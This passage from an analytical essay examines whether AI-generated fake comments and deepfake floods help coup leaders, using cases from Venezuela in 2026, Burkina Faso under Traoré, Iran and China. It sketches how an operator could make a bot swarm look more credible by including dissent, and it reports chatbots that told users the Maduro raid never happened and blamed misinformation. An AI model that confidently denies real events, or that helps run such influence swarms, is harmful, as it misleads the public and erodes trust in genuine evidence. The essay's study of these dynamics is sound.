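which leaves her only about 51 per cent sure. Ten favourable comments in a row would be an unlikely coincidence even in a town that liked the ruler, so fraud is the better explanation. An operator could avoid this by including some dissent, which is one advantage of a swarm over bots that all repeat the same line.

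Real readers may not be this careful. Zerback and Töpfl tested three kinds of advance warning about forged comments. Only one protected readers, and its effect soon wore off.

Other experiments tested how people respond when they know or suspect they are dealing with AI. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), 70.2 per cent of participants who met an AI bot chose to follow it at least once, and it influenced them even when they suspected it was artificial. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) found that labelling a discussion bot as AI hardly changed how people experienced the conversation. In the experiment with abstract shapes, people at first resisted copying partners they thought were AI, but gradually adopted the agents' wording as it became the norm.

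These results don't refute the sceptic, because a bot can offer a good argument or a true fact even when people know it is a bot. But once they know, its opinion should not count as evidence of what their neighbours think. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), which reviews mixed findings on whether people conform to machines, cites a study in which people discussing social issues did not consider a claim more reliable when several AI agents agreed on it. AI agents that are openly identified may therefore be able to persuade people without creating a convincing majority, and a usurper who wanted to create one would have to hide that his agents were AI.

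If people find out about the AI accounts, the ruler's opponents may suffer too. In the calculation above, the same suspicion would make ten real comments against the ruler almost worthless as evidence. Schroeder and colleagues warn in the 2025 paper that some operators may welcome exposure for this reason, and that people could falsely accuse real critics of being bots. After a coup, the ruler's supporters might dismiss a genuine call for a strike as the work of foreign bots.

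Distrust on both sides can hurt a ruler's opponents more than the ruler. A ruler whose troops hold the ministries may need only acquiescence. His opponents need people to trust each other's promises, and people who can't tell whether others will join a strike are likely to stay at work. But distrust would also hurt a ruler who wants recognition or legitimacy, because nobody would believe the real support he had.

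According to the 2025 paper, people who distrust ordinary accounts are likely to pay more attention to celebrities, verified accounts and professional journalists. In a coup, they would presumably also look to judges, bishops and well-known generals, whose endorsements take time to win. Exposing the fake accounts could then make acceptance of the new ruler depend on the slower endorsements they were meant to replace.

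### Competition from the street

People also get information offline during a political crisis. In the 2016 coup attempt in Turkey, mosques called on people to resist, and people in the street heard the call together. Fake accounts would have had to contradict what thousands of people had just heard for themselves.

Jones also describes a case from Qatar, a few weeks after Saied's seizure of power. The hashtag "Qatar revolts" spread with the help of bots, paid accounts and the hacked accounts of an Indian entrepreneur and an Australian journalist. Twitter suspended at least 350 accounts. People in Qatar could see that there was no revolt, but readers in other countries might have been less sure. In Tunisia, the crowds in the streets were broadly consistent with the Tunisian hashtag's message that people welcomed the seizure, so any separate effect of the tweets is hard to detect.

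To add such offline evidence to the example of the local news page, suppose that readers form half of their impression from the page and half from people they meet, 60 per cent of whom oppose the ruler. Twenty fake comments a day would then push the opposing share down to about 44 per cent, where it would settle. Without the conversations, the share would fall to 25 per cent in a week and keep falling.

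This protection depends on people still talking to each other. After a violent coup, a shopkeeper may avoid discussing politics with customers because one of them could be an informer. Curfews would keep people indoors, and soldiers might break up gatherings before anybody could judge their size. People would then rely more on online comments to judge public opinion. But if people feared the ruler too much to talk politics in shops, most would probably already acquiesce without a swarm of AI accounts.

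## Venezuela 2026: floods of AI content after a ruler's removal

US forces seized Nicolás Maduro in Caracas before dawn on 3 January 2026 and took him to New York to face drug-trafficking charges. AI-generated pictures of the deposed president spread around the world that month, at a time when many Venezuelans were afraid to talk politics even with their neighbours. Because a foreign power removed Maduro, rather than domestic plotters, the case offers little evidence of how coup plotters win over their own army. But it shows how quickly AI content can spread in the hours when nobody is sure who is in charge.

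### Fakes before photographs

President Donald Trump announced Maduro's capture that morning without publishing a picture of him. EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* (2026), a fact-check by European public broadcasters, reports that an image of Maduro between two agents of the US Drug Enforcement Administration began to spread soon afterwards. Sharper pictures of him beside an aircraft followed, some in an Instagram slideshow with a Spanish caption. The broadcasters found in the fake images the hidden watermark that Google's AI tools add. According to EBU Spotlight's *How AI fakes outpaced reality in the Maduro raid* (2026), they exposed the fakes hours before the White House released a real photo. The real photo showed Maduro in a grey tracksuit, and Trump's caption said he was aboard the USS Iwo Jima.

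PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, reports that one widely shared image of Maduro in custody apparently came from an X user called Ian Weber. On 5 January, he wrote that a photo he had made with AI "went viral worldwide".

The best-known video shows an elderly woman weeping on her knees, young men saying in Spanish that the dictator has finally fallen, and a woman thanking Trump. The earliest copy PolitiFact found was a 3 January TikTok post by curiousmindusa, an account that had shared other AI videos. An X account called Wall Street Apes reposted the video with English subtitles. Elon Musk, who owns X, then reshared it, according to ARY News' *Musk reshares AI-generated Venezuelan celebration clip after US military operation*. In one clip, a girl in the background vanishes, and several Venezuelan flags have the wrong number of stars.

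The audience figures below come from PolitiFact, DW and Graphika, a company that studies online influence campaigns.

| Content | Who posted it | Recorded audience |
|---|---|---|
| AI image of Maduro held by soldiers | Benny Johnson, a conservative activist, on Facebook | 14,000 shares |
| AI video of weeping Venezuelans | Wall Street Apes, on X | 5.3 million views |
| AI video of street celebrations | An Instagram user | More than 4.5 million views |
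| AI images of Maduro's booking | An X user | 1.4 million views |
| Real footage of a 2024 protest, presented as a celebration | Alex Jones, a conspiracy theorist | 2 million views by 5 January |

None of these figures shows where the viewers were. The English subtitles suggest an American audience. MCAC's *How an information vacuum about Maduro’s capture was filled with deepfakes* (2026), on a Maryland government site, describes millions of views across Europe. In *AI Images of Nicolás Maduro’s Arrest Circulate on Numerous Media Outlets*, Lakić (2026) found that websites in the Bosnian-language area published a fake arrest photo the same day.

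The people fact-checkers identified as making the fakes seem to have been AI enthusiasts rather than government propagandists. Graphika argues that speed and a popular story matter more than realism in such fakes, because people engage with content that supports what they already think. A usurper could therefore benefit from a flood of fakes that he had not ordered or paid for, although he could not control it.

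### Who governed next

According to Phenomenal World's *Bolivarian Twilight* (2026), Vice-President Delcy Rodríguez reappeared only after the US forces had left, and demanded proof that Maduro was alive. If his own deputy wanted proof, an army officer was unlikely to accept a picture from an unknown account. Hours later, Trump announced that the United States would "run Venezuela", although he was already in talks with cooperative authorities in Caracas.

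Rodríguez condemned the raid as a kidnapping, according to DW's *Venezuela* (2026), but she took over as acting president within days. LatinNews' *Was Maduro betrayed by his inner circle?* (2026) reports that she was sworn in on 6 January.

The armed forces submitted to her authority. They presented her with the baton of command at a military university in Caracas, according to a government press note of 29 January in INE's *Resumen notas enero 2026* (2026). The ceremony is evidence that the officers acquiesced, but it doesn't show what they thought of her. Maduro's defence and interior ministers were still in their posts nearly two months after the raid, according to CSIS's *Venezuelans Welcome U.S. Intervention, But Hope for a Rapid Democratic Transition Post-Maduro* (2026).

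The Supreme Tribunal, the country's highest court, was also still working with Rodríguez's government ten months later. MercoPress' *Soy la persona adecuada* (2026) reports that in October the tribunal ruled that a reform presented by the National Assembly was constitutional. Meanwhile, the opposition was negotiating with Rodríguez over a plan to replace the tribunal's members.

Several foreign governments condemned the raid as a violation of Venezuelan sovereignty. But the US government, which had carried it out and mattered most to Rodríguez, chose to work with her. It began easing sanctions and restored diplomatic relations on 5 March, according to *Aftermath of US intervention* (2026), a report by the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA). The US State Department has since indicated that she should leave the presidency in 2027. On 29 October, she promised elections but gave no date.

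Rodríguez's case is therefore a poor test of how quickly institutions accept a ruler from outside the government. Commanders, judges and officials could keep obeying mostly the same people as before, and the foreign power that removed Maduro did not ask them to stop. A colonel who had just overthrown the whole government would not have these advantages.

### What Venezuelans told pollsters

Three pollsters surveyed people inside Venezuela in January. AtlasIntel's *La intervención de EE.UU. en Venezuela* (2026) covers 1,539 residents recruited while browsing the web. Political Wire's *Venezuelans Say Machado Should Lead Country* (2026) reports that respondents favoured the opposition leader María Corina Machado to govern. Premise, which ran the first poll in Niger in 2023, conducted a survey for The Economist, and Latin Times reports the results. Gold Glove Consulting's *Los venezolanos mantienen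 la esperanza, pero desean una transición más rápida* (2026) draws on face-to-face interviews with 1,000 people. Perfil's *Encuesta en Venezuela* compares two later AtlasIntel polls on Rodríguez's performance.

| Pollster | Fieldwork | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AtlasIntel | 5–11 January | 51.6% want Machado to lead, 14% want Rodríguez |
| Premise | 9–13 January | Only 13% express even mild opposition to the operation |
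| Gold Glove Consulting | 24–30 January | 55% support Maduro's arrest; 73% view Rodríguez unfavourably |
| AtlasIntel, with Bloomberg | February | 37% approve of Rodríguez's performance, 44.3% disapprove |
| AtlasIntel, with Bloomberg | About nine months later | 20.4% approve, 63.9% disapprove |

Most people who took a side welcomed Maduro's removal, but only a minority supported the woman who replaced him. In a Gold Glove poll, 67 per cent of respondents said they would vote for Machado's coalition and 25 per cent for her.

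Fear probably led some people interviewed at the end of January to hide their approval of Maduro's removal, so the 55 per cent figure may be too low. WLRN (2026), a Miami radio station, reports that security forces pursued people suspected of supporting the removal. In the Gold Glove survey, 73 per cent of opposition supporters and 80 per cent of independents felt little or no comfort in discussing politics with neighbours, while most supporters of Chavismo, the movement that Hugo Chávez founded and Maduro inherited, felt comfortable doing so.

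Discontent with Maduro was also much older than the videos. Observers of the July 2024 presidential election collected more than 80 per cent of the tallies, which gave him 30 per cent of the vote and his opponent 67. In mid-2025, fewer than four in ten Venezuelans approved of the country's leadership, according to Gallup's *Decade of Distress Clouds Venezuela's Future*. *Most Venezuelans Consider a U.S. Military Action “Necessary and Legitimate”* (Hernández, 2025) describes a qualitative study in fourteen states, in which most participants considered international action against the regime, including military action, necessary and legitimate. Such a study can't establish what share of the country agreed, but it shows that people were voicing this view before the AI videos appeared.

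Rodríguez's approval fell between February and April (Caracas Chronicles, *Delcy’s Approval Is Already Slipping*, 2026). It then dropped to 20 per cent while she kept governing. For most of the year, Venezuelans acquiesced to her rule without approving of it, much as they had under Maduro after 2017.

### Could the videos have mattered inside Venezuela?

The videos could have reached Venezuelans. ab-mag's *False images circulate online after Maduro's arrest. See real photos* (2026), a repost of a press story, reports that false visuals flooded WhatsApp groups and chats. It also reports that years of restrictions on independent media have left people reliant on social platforms, foreign outlets and a shrinking number of local journalists. It does not report how many Venezuelans saw the weeping woman.

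People in Venezuela who saw the video could compare it with what was happening outside their windows. Noris Sotu, a journalist in Caracas, told DW that she saw neither protests nor celebrations because people were afraid. PolitiFact also found that anti-Maduro feeling was muted in the streets. The largest gathering in the reports from that weekend was a Sunday rally of about 2,000 Maduro supporters. Viewers abroad could not check the streets themselves, so the video was more likely to mislead them about how openly Venezuelans were celebrating.

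The content also did not suit the new ruler. The people in the video thank Trump for removing Maduro, whereas Rodríguez had denounced the removal and kept Maduro's ministers. A shopkeeper in Caracas who found the video persuasive might have viewed the raid more favorably without accepting Rodríguez. The video could even have made Rodríguez's position harder. If frightened opponents had believed that others were already celebrating, more of them might have gone into the streets to demand that the rest of the government leave too.

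No pollster asked people what they had seen online, so the videos could have had a small effect. But they aren't needed to explain any of the results, because most voters had rejected Maduro eighteen months earlier and Rodríguez took over a government whose officials already obeyed her colleagues.

### How flooding differs from persuasion

Flooding can work even if nobody believes the posts, while persuasion requires people to believe a particular claim. A flood distracts people from news they might have acted on. It also gives journalists more material to check before they can confirm anything, and it makes true reports easier to deny, because anyone can call an inconvenient picture fake. The posts don't have to agree with one another, unlike posts from fake accounts that imitate a consensus.

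Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten of the 100 posts about a crisis are reliable and that a clerk reads 40 of the posts at random before work. She will see four reliable ones on average. If somebody adds 300 fakes, that number falls to

40 × 10/400 = 1.

Fact-checkers who can examine 20 posts an hour would have needed five hours for the original 100, but now need 20 hours for all 400. The clerk goes to work knowing less about the ruler, although nobody has changed her opinion of him.

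The best evidence that a government has deliberately used distraction comes from China and predates modern AI. In *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction, Not Engaged Argument* (2017), Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts analysed leaked emails from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district in southern China. The emails contained more than 43,000 posts that government employees had written while posing as ordinary citizens. The employees mostly praised China, its history and the Communist Party, and avoided arguments and contentious subjects, although many people had assumed that such writers argued with the government's critics.

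The posts also came in bursts, often around events that might have led to protests. King, Pan and Roberts concluded that the purpose was to change the subject before people could organise. They estimated that the government produced about 448 million such posts a year, though they extrapolated this figure from a single district.

Their study is strong evidence of what the government tried to do, but it did not measure how many protests the posts prevented. China's government could also delete posts and arrest organisers, so even a fall in protests would have been hard to attribute to distraction alone. The writers also worked for a state that had been in place for decades. With AI, a new ruler would not need to assemble such a staff, but he would still need control of the platforms to remove his opponents' posts.

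### When authentic pictures look fake

During the Iran war of 2026, some people dismissed true reports. On 28 February, a US strike hit a school in the southern city of Minab. Iranian authorities reported around 170 dead, at least 110 of them schoolchildren. Days later, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) describes how some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora immediately called the photograph AI-generated. Investigators later confirmed the photograph was authentic.

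The Iranian state had spent years dismissing evidence of its violence as foreign fabrication, and its reputation now made people less likely to believe it when it published a real photograph. Similarly, during the attacks of June 2025, some Iranians inside the country assumed that the regime was inventing or exaggerating civilian deaths until they saw the consequences for themselves. Many also distrusted Israel's evacuation warnings. AI-generated emergency alerts and imitations of official messages were circulating at the same time, and people had to guess which warnings were real.

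Much of this disbelief clearly came from old distrust of the government. The diaspora accounts had reasons to reject a government photograph long before image generators existed, and Alimardani and Rigot do not estimate how much AI added. But AI did give the accounts a plausible excuse for rejecting one. Anyone can write "It's AI" in a second, while an investigator may need days to show that a photograph is real.

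The usual clues that an image is AI-generated can also mislead. PolitiFact correctly identified a picture as fake, citing illegible writing on protest signs as evidence. But users of the social network Bluesky accused Saeed Ismail, a displaced young man raising money in Gaza, of being an AI creation because his blanket had garbled English embroidered on it, which is common on mass-produced textiles. An article in The Telegraph India about AI-generated propaganda predicts that people will get better at spotting fakes but will also more often mistake authentic material for fakes. This is plausible, though the article doesn't test it.

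A usurper could dismiss real footage of soldiers shooting protesters as AI-generated, which would give supporters who wanted to believe him an excuse to do so. His opponents could also dismiss genuine footage of a general pledging loyalty to him.

Doubts about a single fact can also end abruptly. Maduro appeared in court in New York only two days after the first pictures of him in custody came out. Photographers took pictures of him on the way there, and Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, used authentic images of his arrival to show how the fake differed. A flood of AI content could hardly have hidden his capture for weeks.

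### What chatbots answered on the morning of the raid

On 3 January, some people who may have turned to an AI assistant to avoid the flood on social media would have got a worse answer than they would have found there. A little before 9 a.m. Eastern time, the magazine WIRED asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and the AI search service Perplexity, why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured Maduro. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen," as quoted in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* recounts that ChatGPT then blamed the confusion on sensational headlines and misinformation on social media. Perplexity also got it wrong, while Claude and Gemini did not.

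A language model learns from text collected up to a certain date. Without searching the web, it can only describe the world as it was before then. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) points out that chatbots that can search are not always set up to do so when the news is changing fast. WIRED asked one question at one moment, so its test can't give an error rate, and newer models may search more readily.

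The mistake also appeared on at least one page about the test. msinformationtech's *AI Chatbots and Real-Time News* (2026), a blog post that appears to be machine-written, describes the raid as a "fictional event" that WIRED had used to test the chatbots. A reader looking for a second source could have found the same error presented as background.

These errors would have helped the old ruler rather than a new one. On the morning of a coup, an official might ask her assistant whether the president has fallen. If the answer is that he is still in office and that reports of his fall are misinformation, she has a reason to ignore the usurper's first orders. The error would last only until the assistant searched for the news, but plotters may depend on those first hours. They would find the error hard to prevent unless they controlled the assistant.

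### Whom does confusion help?

A flood of AI content could make it harder for opponents to organise a strike, but it could also drown out a new ruler's claim to be in charge. Officers deciding whether to join a coup need to believe that it is winning, which is why plotters have usually tried to make one clear announcement.

Suppose that a strike will go ahead only if five union leaders all believe that the call for it is genuine. Each believes it with a probability of 0.8, independently of the others. The chance that all five do is

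0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33.

If a flood of fakes halves the probability that each leader believes the call, from 0.8 to 0.4, the chance that all five believe it falls to about 0.01. The same calculation applies to a usurper who needs five garrison commanders to believe his broadcast. But he may be able to phone the commanders or send officers they know, whereas the organisers of a national strike have to reach far more people, mostly in public.

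People who don't know what to believe will probably carry on as before or wait. That helps a ruler who already controls the ministries, but not plotters who still need other garrisons to join them. In the example of the army with 100 commanders, a flood of AI content that left the undecided commanders unsure would leave the ten plotters on their own. Flooding should therefore be more useful for keeping power after the first days than for taking it in the first hours.

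Venezuela offers some support for this. Trump claimed to be running the country, while Rodríguez governed it and insisted that Maduro was still its legitimate president. At the end of January, 43 per cent of Gold Glove's respondents thought she ran Venezuela and another 43 per cent thought Trump did. Officers and officials obeyed her anyway. However, the contradictory claims came from real politicians, so AI can't have caused much of the confusion. Her officials could also keep following familiar orders without settling who was in charge.

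A ruler who gains from confusion in his first week may still need people to believe him a week later when he says that the banks are safe or that an amnesty is genuine. In Iran, people who had learned to distrust official statements still distrusted them after they became true. Some believed only what they had seen for themselves, and a ruler cannot persuade such people faster by publishing more.

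## Burkina Faso 2022 to 2026: AI videos in support of a military ruler

Captain Ibrahim Traoré was 34 when he led a coup on 30 September 2022 in Burkina Faso, a West African country of about 23 million people. He still holds power, and AI videos in which fake versions of Beyoncé, Justin Bieber and the Pope praise him have reached millions of viewers. The AI videos that spread after Maduro's capture celebrated a ruler's fall but did not help his successor. Burkina Faso is therefore the closest existing case of AI propaganda for a ruler who seized power, although most of the videos appeared years after the coup.

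### Reported support came first

Traoré overthrew Lieutenant Colonel Paul-Henri Damiba, who had taken power in a coup in January 2022 and failed to contain a jihadist insurgency. Premise launched a survey while Traoré's coup was still under way. Its *Burkina Faso's Latest Coup* (2022), published on 3 October, reports that 36 per cent of the 550 respondents strongly supported the coup, 24 per cent somewhat supported it and 33 per cent were neutral.

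As in Niger a year later, the firm used a convenience sample, mostly of men, so its figures don't reliably represent the whole country. Some respondents also seem to have been cautious. Although 52 per cent called Damiba's efforts to improve security unsuccessful, only 35 per cent said they opposed his leadership, and 19 per cent preferred not to answer. Damiba could still have won at that point, and people who were neutral about the coup may also have been waiting to see how it ended. Respondents most often chose dissatisfaction with Damiba's leadership and with the fight against extremists as the main motives for the coup, and both grievances predated it.

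The first AI videos that researchers describe appeared about four months later. Georgetown Security Studies Review reports that deepfakes showing supposed "American Pan-Africans" endorsing the junta appeared days after it ordered French forces to leave. The journal dates this to 2022, but *The cyber-fueled cult of Ibrahim Traoré* (Olaigbe, 2026) dates the order to January 2023.

By August 2024, AI content about Traoré was common on TikTok. DFRLab's *TikTok accounts target West Africa with AI-generated content promoting Putin* examined twelve French-language accounts, at least eight of which appeared to use AI narration, often over footage from real broadcasters. One account had more than 100,000 followers and at least 140 videos labelled as AI-generated. But audiences were still modest. One of the most popular videos, which showed Traoré greeting Russia's foreign minister, had about 80,000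 plays.

AI videos of celebrities supporting Traoré began to appear in spring 2025. According to AFP's *Fake AI videos of R. Kelly, pope spread cult of Burkina* (2025), videos exalting him multiplied around the time that an American general reportedly accused him of using the country's gold reserves for his own protection. By July, an AI-generated R. Kelly song had more than two million views. According to New Lines Magazine's *Africa’s AI Strongmen*, one invented speech about colonialism reached an audience of more than 26 million.

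| Date | Events and signs of support | AI material |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September to 3 October 2022 | Coup; 60% of Premise respondents express some support | None reported |
| January 2023 | Junta orders French forces to leave | Fake "American Pan-Africans" endorse the junta |
| August 2024 | Traoré is nearly two years into his rule | AI narration is common on pro-junta TikTok accounts |
| January 2025 | Crowd in Ghana cheers Traoré | Earlier videos continue |
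| April to July 2025 | Protests against the American general's remarks | Celebrity songs and invented speeches |
| March 2026 | Traoré appears in public after rumours of his arrest | Fake arrest videos and an altered news broadcast |
| 30 September 2026 | Thousands attend a rally for the coup's fourth anniversary | Pro-Traoré images still circulate, including one of a giant statue |

The AI videos came too late to explain the support reported in the first week, or why soldiers and officials obeyed Traoré at the start. Other propaganda might help explain the early support. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Burkina Faso* points out that Russian campaigns were stirring up anti-French feeling before the coup. Online activists also worked for Traoré early on, but that work doesn't require AI.

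Even Traoré's fame abroad came before the celebrity songs. Dubawa's *Inside the AI-driven propaganda elevating Burkina Faso’s leader, Ibrahim Traoré* describes the inauguration of Ghana's president on 7 January 2025, which at least 21 heads of state attended. A Nigerian columnist who was there thought Traoré probably got the loudest ovation. The earlier TikTok videos may have contributed to that welcome, but the fake R. Kelly song did not yet exist.

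### Who makes the videos?

Some of the people promoting Traoré online belong to an organised group, the Rapid Communication Intervention Battalions (BIR-C). allAfrica's *RSF accuse Ibrahim Traoré de posséder une «milice numérique»* (2026) summarises a July 2026 investigation into the group by Reporters Without Borders (RSF), which campaigns for press freedom. RSF alleges that Traoré created the group as soon as he took power, and that its members include activists, people close to the government and a serving minister. They insult and threaten critics, particularly journalists, and spread false stories that favour the junta.

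The communications minister paid tribute to the BIR-C at a flag-raising ceremony on 3 August, which made the group's claim to be a spontaneous citizens' movement harder to believe. RFI's *Burkina Faso* describes it as a group assigned to act on social media for the government. A Burkinabè communications specialist had already told AFP that some of those spreading the AI videos worked for the BIR-C, while others did it for money.

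There is good evidence of the commercial motive. Two of the TikTok accounts that DFRLab studied promoted a marketing agency, and a related YouTube channel carried an advertisement for a furniture cleaner. New Lines Magazine found several accounts selling courses on how to profit from viral AI videos. *The Propaganda Machines Selling Burkina Faso as Africa’s Economic Miracle*, an investigation by the Nigerian disinformation research centre DAIDAC, traced one story about a cotton deal with Bangladesh across several YouTube channels. Near-identical versions appeared within three days of the first, but the stated value of the deal ranged from $70 million to $70 billion. The channels were apparently testing which figure attracted the most viewers. The channel that started the story had 71.5 million views across its 133 videos in less than a year.

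Russia's role is less certain. Ten of the accounts DFRLab examined posted nearly identical material praising Vladimir Putin. An American researcher told AFP that some reports had established Russian connections, particularly in campaigns aimed at Ghana and Nigeria. The Burkinabè specialist ruled out direct Russian influence over the BIR-C and said that Russia merely amplified a message that suited it. DAIDAC noticed that the channels' stories matched Russian ones but found no direct link.

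Jesper Bjarnesen, a researcher at the Nordic Africa Institute in Sweden, says of the celebrity videos that Traoré "himself is not behind these posts". But he adds, in the institute's *Visions of pan-Africanism overshadow repressive rule in Burkina Faso* (2025), that they help Traoré to become a politician rather than just a junta leader. The Foreign Policy Research Institute blames the regime's propaganda forces. Neither offers evidence of who made any particular song, and both could be partly right. Traoré could have an organisation that harasses journalists without having ordered any of the songs, such as the one with a fake R. Kelly.

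If creators seeking income made many of the videos, Traoré's popularity may be as much a cause of the videos as a result of them, because people who earn money from views choose subjects that already attract an audience. The songs appeared after the cheers in Accra, which would fit this explanation.

But Traoré can't tell such creators what to say. In March 2026, dozens of TikTok videos claimed that Donald Trump had ordered Traoré's arrest. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Ibrahim Traoré «arrêté par Trump»* (2026) reports that they had more than three million views in total and used the same AI-generated male voice. Traoré attended a cabinet meeting on 19 March and celebrations for the end of Ramadan the next day, which disproved the story. Whoever made the videos may also have just wanted views. During a coup attempt, a similar rumour could persuade wavering officers that Traoré had already lost.

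### Admirers in Ghana, Nigeria and Kenya

The celebrity songs are mostly in English, which few people in Burkina Faso speak. The American researcher told AFP that the campaigns aimed to extend Traoré's personality cult to the country's English-speaking neighbours.

Traoré has admirers in Nigeria and Kenya. In May 2025, a well-known Islamic scholar in Kano, in northern Nigeria, praised him in a Friday sermon and criticised Nigeria's own leaders. According to Dubawa, many people who commented on a BBC Hausa post about him that month wished for a leader like him. In Kenya, the journalist Samira Sawlani told New Lines Magazine that friends with little interest in politics repeated stories about the change he was bringing, and that her landlady wanted "someone like that" too.

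Some admirers know the videos are fake. John Mutuma, a law student in Nairobi, shares them anyway because they "speak to a truth" he feels. Under the invented speech about colonialism, one viewer wrote, "If this is AI, then let AI lead us." These viewers treat the videos more like campaign songs than news, so labelling the videos as AI-generated would probably not reduce their appeal much.

It is much harder to tell how many opinions the videos changed. The 100 most viewed TikTok videos that New Lines analysed had 144 million views in total, but the sample also included videos about the two generals fighting each other in Sudan. The view counts don't show where viewers lived or what they already thought. Many of Traoré's admirers were also complaining about their own governments. People in Indonesia, Papua New Guinea and the Solomon Islands reused a fake debate between Traoré and Trump to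 criticise local politicians, according to Lowy Institute research that La Nouvelle Tribune cites.

Approval of Traoré in Nairobi could make it harder for other governments to put pressure on him, though it does not make officials in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso's capital, obey him. Aminu Hayatu, a political scientist in Kano, told Dubawa that fabricated popularity for juntas would make it harder for the regional bloc ECOWAS to keep the peace. Abdullahi Bindawa, who works with ECOWAS, also worried about regional instability, but expected AI propaganda to weaken Traoré's relations with other countries rather than improve his position. Burkina Faso had left ECOWAS by then, so the bloc had already lost much of its influence over the country.

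Admiration for Traoré abroad may matter more for a future coup in another country than for his own. During protests against bad governance in Nigeria in 2024, some demonstrators openly supported the region's juntas and waved Russian flags. DAIDAC quotes Silas Jonathan, who investigates these campaigns, as saying that repeated exposure to invented success stories weakens trust in democracy. The Nigerian protesters also had real grievances, and the celebrity songs did not exist yet. But if such stories make people readier to welcome officers in their own country, AI will have saved a future usurper time by preparing the public before he acts, much as Fujimori's campaign against Congress did in Peru.

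### What people in Burkina Faso can safely say

On 30 September 2026, thousands of people gathered in Ouagadougou to celebrate the fourth anniversary of the coup, and many were probably sincere. Bjarnesen thinks that most Burkinabè backed Traoré when he broke with France, the former colonial power. The junta has also nationalised several mines. But Bilal Tairou, a fact-checker whom New Lines interviewed, says Traoré's popularity "isn't as deep as it seems". Neither cites a poll, and disagreeing in public has become dangerous.

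In June 2024, armed men who said they were from the intelligence agency took away Serge Oulon, a newspaper editor. That month, the television commentator Kalifara Séré disappeared the day after a hearing with the police. ADF (2024), a US military magazine, reports that Séré had recently questioned whether a video of Traoré donating blood was authentic. The video may well have been genuine, but other viewers now had a reason not to voice such doubts.

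Traoré soon acknowledged conscripting a journalist, according to RSF's *Burkina Faso* (2024). In March 2025, the authorities arrested the president and vice-president of the national journalists' association. Both men reappeared in army uniform in a video on 2 April, according to MFWA, a West African press freedom group. RSF's *Where is Moussa Sareba?* attributes a reporter's abduction simply to his use of the word "junta". The army began releasing conscripted journalists in July 2025, but Oulon's whereabouts were still unknown in 2026, according to ABC News' *Burkina Faso junta secretly detained journalist and others, advocacy group says*. A security officer for Traoré had warned other detainees not to speak out.

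A pollster who telephones people in these conditions cannot tell support from preference falsification. The birthday question that researchers used in Tunisia would protect respondents if they trusted it, but pollsters would still have trouble reaching people, because armed groups control nearly half of the country, according to Bjarnesen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Traoré has 70 per cent approval in the half that the state controls and 30 per cent in the other half, and that the halves have equal populations. A poll of only the first half would overstate his national approval by 20 points, even if everyone answered honestly.

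It is therefore unclear whether the AI videos prolonged Traoré's support at home. Repression and the break with France could explain why he faces so little open opposition, even if the videos changed no minds. The videos are also unlikely to win over his most dangerous opponents. Bjarnesen expects Traoré's survival to depend on the insurgency and on whether he can prevent a coup from within his own ranks. By mid-2025, the junta had arrested several officers for allegedly planning a coup.

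### Invented deals and a real insurgency

The videos are more likely to hide Traoré's failures than to win over officers. He promised to restore control quickly, but jihadist attacks have killed thousands more people since then. Online posts, meanwhile, credit him with paying off the national debt, launching Africa's first smartphones and rejecting the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

DAIDAC checked several of the economic claims against official records.

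| Claim | What the records show |
|---|---|
| Traoré rejected IMF loans | The IMF agreed a $302 million programme in September 2023 and approved a further $124.3 million facility in February 2026 |
| Burkina Faso paid off its debt | It owed $10.8 billion abroad in 2024 |
| It signed a $100 billion motorcycle deal with Japan | Japan exports only $3–4 billion of motorcycles a year to the whole world |
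| It turned down $1 billion from Walmart | Walmart's filings mention no such plan, and the best-known video called itself fictional |

One post about the supposed rejection of the IMF got 3.9 million views on X. Much of this content required no advanced technology. On Facebook, users copied and pasted the same message 765 times over three days in January 2025, and it got more than 2.5 million views.

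People abroad have little reason to look up IMF records, so the stories can mislead them for a long time. A trader in Ouagadougou can compare the stories with market prices, but she can't see the villages that the army has lost, and few reporters can tell her about them. The junta has expelled the foreign press, and local outlets censor themselves. According to AFP, even commenting on or sharing online posts about jihadist attack claims can bring one to five years in prison. The videos partly replace the news that the government has suppressed, and without the censorship they would have to compete with reports from the front.

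Invented successes can also harm a ruler. The policy analyst Abdulhaleem Ringim, whom DAIDAC quotes, argues that people become disillusioned once they compare these claims with the real economy, and that the claims distract from genuine achievements. Burkina Faso's economy grew by 5 per cent in 2025, though mainly because gold prices were high. The country also got itself removed from an international list of states with weak controls on money laundering. A ruler who wants legitimacy needs people to notice such results, but they seem unimpressive next to an invented $100 billion deal.

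### An AI-altered news broadcast

Traoré's opponents use AI too. At 1.04 a.m. on 1 March 2026, an X account called Scoop Africa posted what looked like the evening news from RTB, Burkina Faso's state television. The presenter announced that Traoré was sending two infantry battalions to Tehran to help Iran in its war with the United States and Israel. Four minutes later, an account called La Dépêche africaine posted it too, and its post passed 500,000 views.

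allAfrica's *Comment un réseau de désinformation tente de déstabiliser les pays de l'AES* reports that somebody had altered a real newscast with AI. RTB quickly disowned the clip, but users still shared it thousands of times. allAfrica's *How a Disinformation Network Is Destabilising the Alliance of Sahel States* describes the wider network, which the French broadcasters RFI and France 24 investigated together. About ten accounts, several of them posing as news outlets, took part in at least ten campaigns against the juntas of Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger. They falsely claimed, for example, that Burkina Faso had sold a power plant to Russia and had agreed to trials of a Russian vaccine tested only on rabbits.

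According to Facebook's data, most of the pages are based in Côte d'Ivoire, which pro-junta accounts had often attacked. One regional expert thinks some people there decided to respond in kind, but the investigators could not establish who was responsible. The network is small, with 20,000 followers for Scoop Africa on Facebook and 10,000 for La Dépêche africaine on X. It depends on other people, including journalists, to spread its fabricated stories.

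### Do rival campaigns cancel out?

The junta in Burkina Faso can punish people for sharing its opponents' posts, so the two sides do not have equal access to the public. If they did, and had equally good AI, their campaigns might roughly cancel each other out.

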